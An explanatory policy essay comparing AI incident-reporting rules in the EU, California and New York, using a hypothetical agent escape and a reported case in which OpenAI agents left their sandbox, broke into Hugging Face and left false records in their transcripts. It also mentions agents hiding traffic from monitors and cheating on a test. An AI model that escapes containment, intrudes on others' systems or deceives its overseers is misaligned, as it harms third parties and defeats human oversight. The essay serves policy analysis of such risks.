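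Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) gives the deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't follow it must show compliance in another way.

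Under the code, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Of these rules, this one comes closest to naming a type of event, since a breach can be serious before anyone knows what damage it did. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that when infrastructure is disrupted, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report.

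California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
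- Loss of control of a model causes "death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But an autonomous cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody would probably not count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

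New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 used the term "safety incident" and defined it more broadly. It included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An amendment signed in March 2026 changed the definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, sets out the amendment's history.

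| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Actual harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not covered |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Mostly actual harm, but also a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | Covered only if the breach counts as serious |
| California | Actual harm, or deception that shows a raised risk | 15 days | Only the deception cases |
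| New York | As in California | 72 hours | Only the deception cases |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### An escape with no known damage

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 a developer in San Francisco learns that an agent has left its test environment. The agent reached the internet, logged into another company's server and read some files, but nobody has found any damage. The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the agent's model, runs it partly in New York, sells it in the EU and has signed the EU code.

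| Rule | Who would report, and to whom | Deadline if the rule applies | Whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, to a national market surveillance authority | None | No, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the market |
| EU code | Developer, to the AI Office | 6 March | Unclear, because "serious" may or may not include a break-in without damage |
| California | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Probably not |
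| New York | Developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Probably not |

None of these rules requires the company whose server the agent entered to report the incident, although data-protection or other laws might apply to it. The company could still file a report in either state, because both accept reports from the public.

If the agent ran on a research model that the developer never intended to sell, the developer could also argue that the EU code's duties did not cover that model.

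In the two states, a report would depend on the deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the same definition, which Illinois also uses, to the Hugging Face break-in. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though the public evidence in July left this open. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody, did limited financial harm and was many steps away from a mass disaster. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* also concludes that the event would not have triggered a report in any of the three states.

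An official from California's Office of Emergency Services agreed, testifying at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. METR published its findings 16 days later, including the false records that agents had left in their transcripts. These records strengthen the case that the agents used deception, but they do little to show that a catastrophe had become more likely.

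A developer therefore has to judge whether an event raised the risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it must report. Nobody can calculate that risk for an escaped agent, so these laws tend to leave out the events that are hardest to assess. Arnold and Llerena object that this judgement requires information that reports are supposed to produce. New York's deadline can start when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, but the developer must reasonably believe that the event meets every part of the definition. The NRC, by contrast, can send a team because an event is poorly understood.

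New facts could change the answer in the hypothetical case. Evidence that the agent had hidden its traffic from the developer's monitors would strengthen the case for a report in both states. If the agent used passwords from the files to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient died, the developer would clearly have to report a loss of control "causing death". But by then the authorities would probably know about the death, and it would be too late to warn other developers about the escape.

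Even a report filed with California might not help an analyst much. The state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Reports under the EU code also include a timeline, the chain of events, corrective actions and the root cause. To compare escapes, an analyst would also need details that Arnold and Llerena list, such as how hard the sandbox was to leave, what instructions the agents had and whether similar events had happened before.

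### The case for a narrow trigger

A broad trigger could overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor faults. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Companies have reason to fear that a report will bring penalties or expose trade secrets. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests. According to act legal, the European Commission's guidance states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

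The number of reports is hard to predict, but one count suggests it could be manageable. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, the company had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has.

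If the figures are right, voluntary disclosure had revealed at most about a third of the incidents. Eighty brief reports from one company would be fewer than half the number the NRC received from reactor operators in 2024. Developers would file many more reports if they had to report every unsanctioned action, however small. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing more time for events like the Hugging Face break-in, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. An office could then receive reports of near misses in batches and set urgent deadlines only for ongoing dangers.

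The attorney general's suit relies on nuisance and unfair-competition law, so a state can act against a developer without a report under SB 53. But a lawsuit comes months after the event and concerns one company, so other developers won't learn from it in the first week that their test environments may have the same flaw.

### Whether anyone keeps a public list

None of these laws creates a public list of near misses like the NRC's 1994 appendix of unscored events. California's emergency office must publish an annual report from 2027 with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. Neither report has to include events below the threshold. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send both states summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.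 The summaries are confidential, and they need not list individual escapes because they only cover the assessments.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the closest thing to a public list of AI precursor events. Its incident monitor collects news about AI and labels events as incidents if they led to harm and as hazards if they plausibly could have. Calling an event a hazard does not require a probability, so the monitor can include events that have none. But the label does not rank these events, and an AI's escape will not appear if no journalist hears about it.

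OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the entry for the Hugging Face break-in, shows another weakness. It is an AI-generated summary from July, which states that the agents wanted to cheat on a test and that no customer data was stolen. METR's later findings cast doubt on the first claim, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The page warns that the text is not an official OECD view.

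The AI Incident Database, a private project, has a more cautious entry, *Incident 1604*, which attributes the account to OpenAI and describes what the models "allegedly" did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting systems in aviation and health care collect near misses as well as accidents, but it defines an AI agent incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm. An analyst who followed that definition would leave out the hypothetical escape too.

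### When a company cannot rule a capability out

AI companies also have internal rules that apply before a model causes an incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by the severe harm they could enable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the highest level, Critical, roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

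A test can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the company treats the model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it is not.

OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber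 capabilities. The wider rollout began two days later, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The rule therefore brought in stricter controls 25 days before OpenAI's final decision. That decision suggests the caution was justified, although OpenAI made both judgements itself. The operators at Dresden 2 had taken the same approach to the air in their cooling pipe.

But the rule ranks capabilities, not events. Astra would be Critical even if it had never left a sandbox, and ten escapes by a much weaker model would go unranked. After the hypothetical escape, the developer could use the rule to decide how securely to run the model from then on, but not to decide how serious the escape was or whether to tell anyone about it.

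A simple example shows the cost. Suppose a company tests ten models. It clears five and can't decide about the rest, of which two are dangerous and three harmless. If it restricts all five doubtful models, it restricts three unnecessarily. If it releases all five without restrictions, it releases two dangerous ones. Let H be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the average cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting all five is better if

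2H > 3C,

or in other words if H is more than 1.5 times C. For a model that could attack hospitals or power grids, H is probably much larger than that. C is not trivial, though, because restrictions can delay a product and deprive security staff of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

The company does not know what share of models are dangerous. The rule becomes less useful if testers can no longer clear any new model, because every model would then get the same label and staff could not use it to decide which one needs the most attention. A company that designs and marks its own tests also has an incentive to make a capability easy to rule out.

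### Attempts to calculate the risk

Some researchers want to adapt PRA to AI, so that developers would estimate risks instead of relying only on thresholds. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a procedure with these steps:

1. Assessors look for hazards by going through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use.
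2. They trace paths from these features to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They put the likelihood and severity of each path into bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.
4. They combine the results in a report card.

The numbers come from test results where they exist, and otherwise from judgement guided by reference scales. The second step could help with the hypothetical escape even without a number. Assessors working backwards from an attack on thousands of companies would have to ask what stopped the agent after one server, a question no state reporting form includes.

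Probability bands are harder to defend when assessors multiply them. Suppose the path from an escape to a major attack has five steps, and assessors can only say that each has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The product lies between 10^-10 and 10^-5, a range of 100,000 to one. If the errors are independent and every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall within a range of about 130 to one. If one mistaken belief about the model affects every step, the errors do not cancel, and the wider range is the safer guide. Even the narrower range could support opposite decisions, depending on where a company sets its limit for acceptable risk.

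Wisakanto and colleagues have built a workbook that lets developers try the method. But completing the workbook does not show that the estimates are right, and there are too few AI accidents to check them against.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and divided each attack into stages. For each model, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The estimates came from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts, who used scores on hacking tests as a guide. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainties.

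Invented figures show how such a model works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $57.6 million |

AI nearly triples the expected damage here, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. One advantage of the method is that it shows this combined effect, which readers might underestimate if they saw only the separate changes. They can also replace any doubtful figure and recalculate the total.

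The weakest step is inferring the risk of a real attack from a test score. An AI model may do well on a hacking test because the test resembles its training data, or badly because it lacks tools that a real attacker would give it. Asking a language model to play an expert adds estimates, but they are not independent observations. The nine risk models cover people who misuse AI, so they do not give the probability that an agent will leave its test environment by itself.

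Early probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for reactors had similar weaknesses, but analysts could compare their models with thousands of reports of events that had harmed nobody. Developers have begun to build such models for AI, but laws that require reports only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage will supply very few events to test them against.
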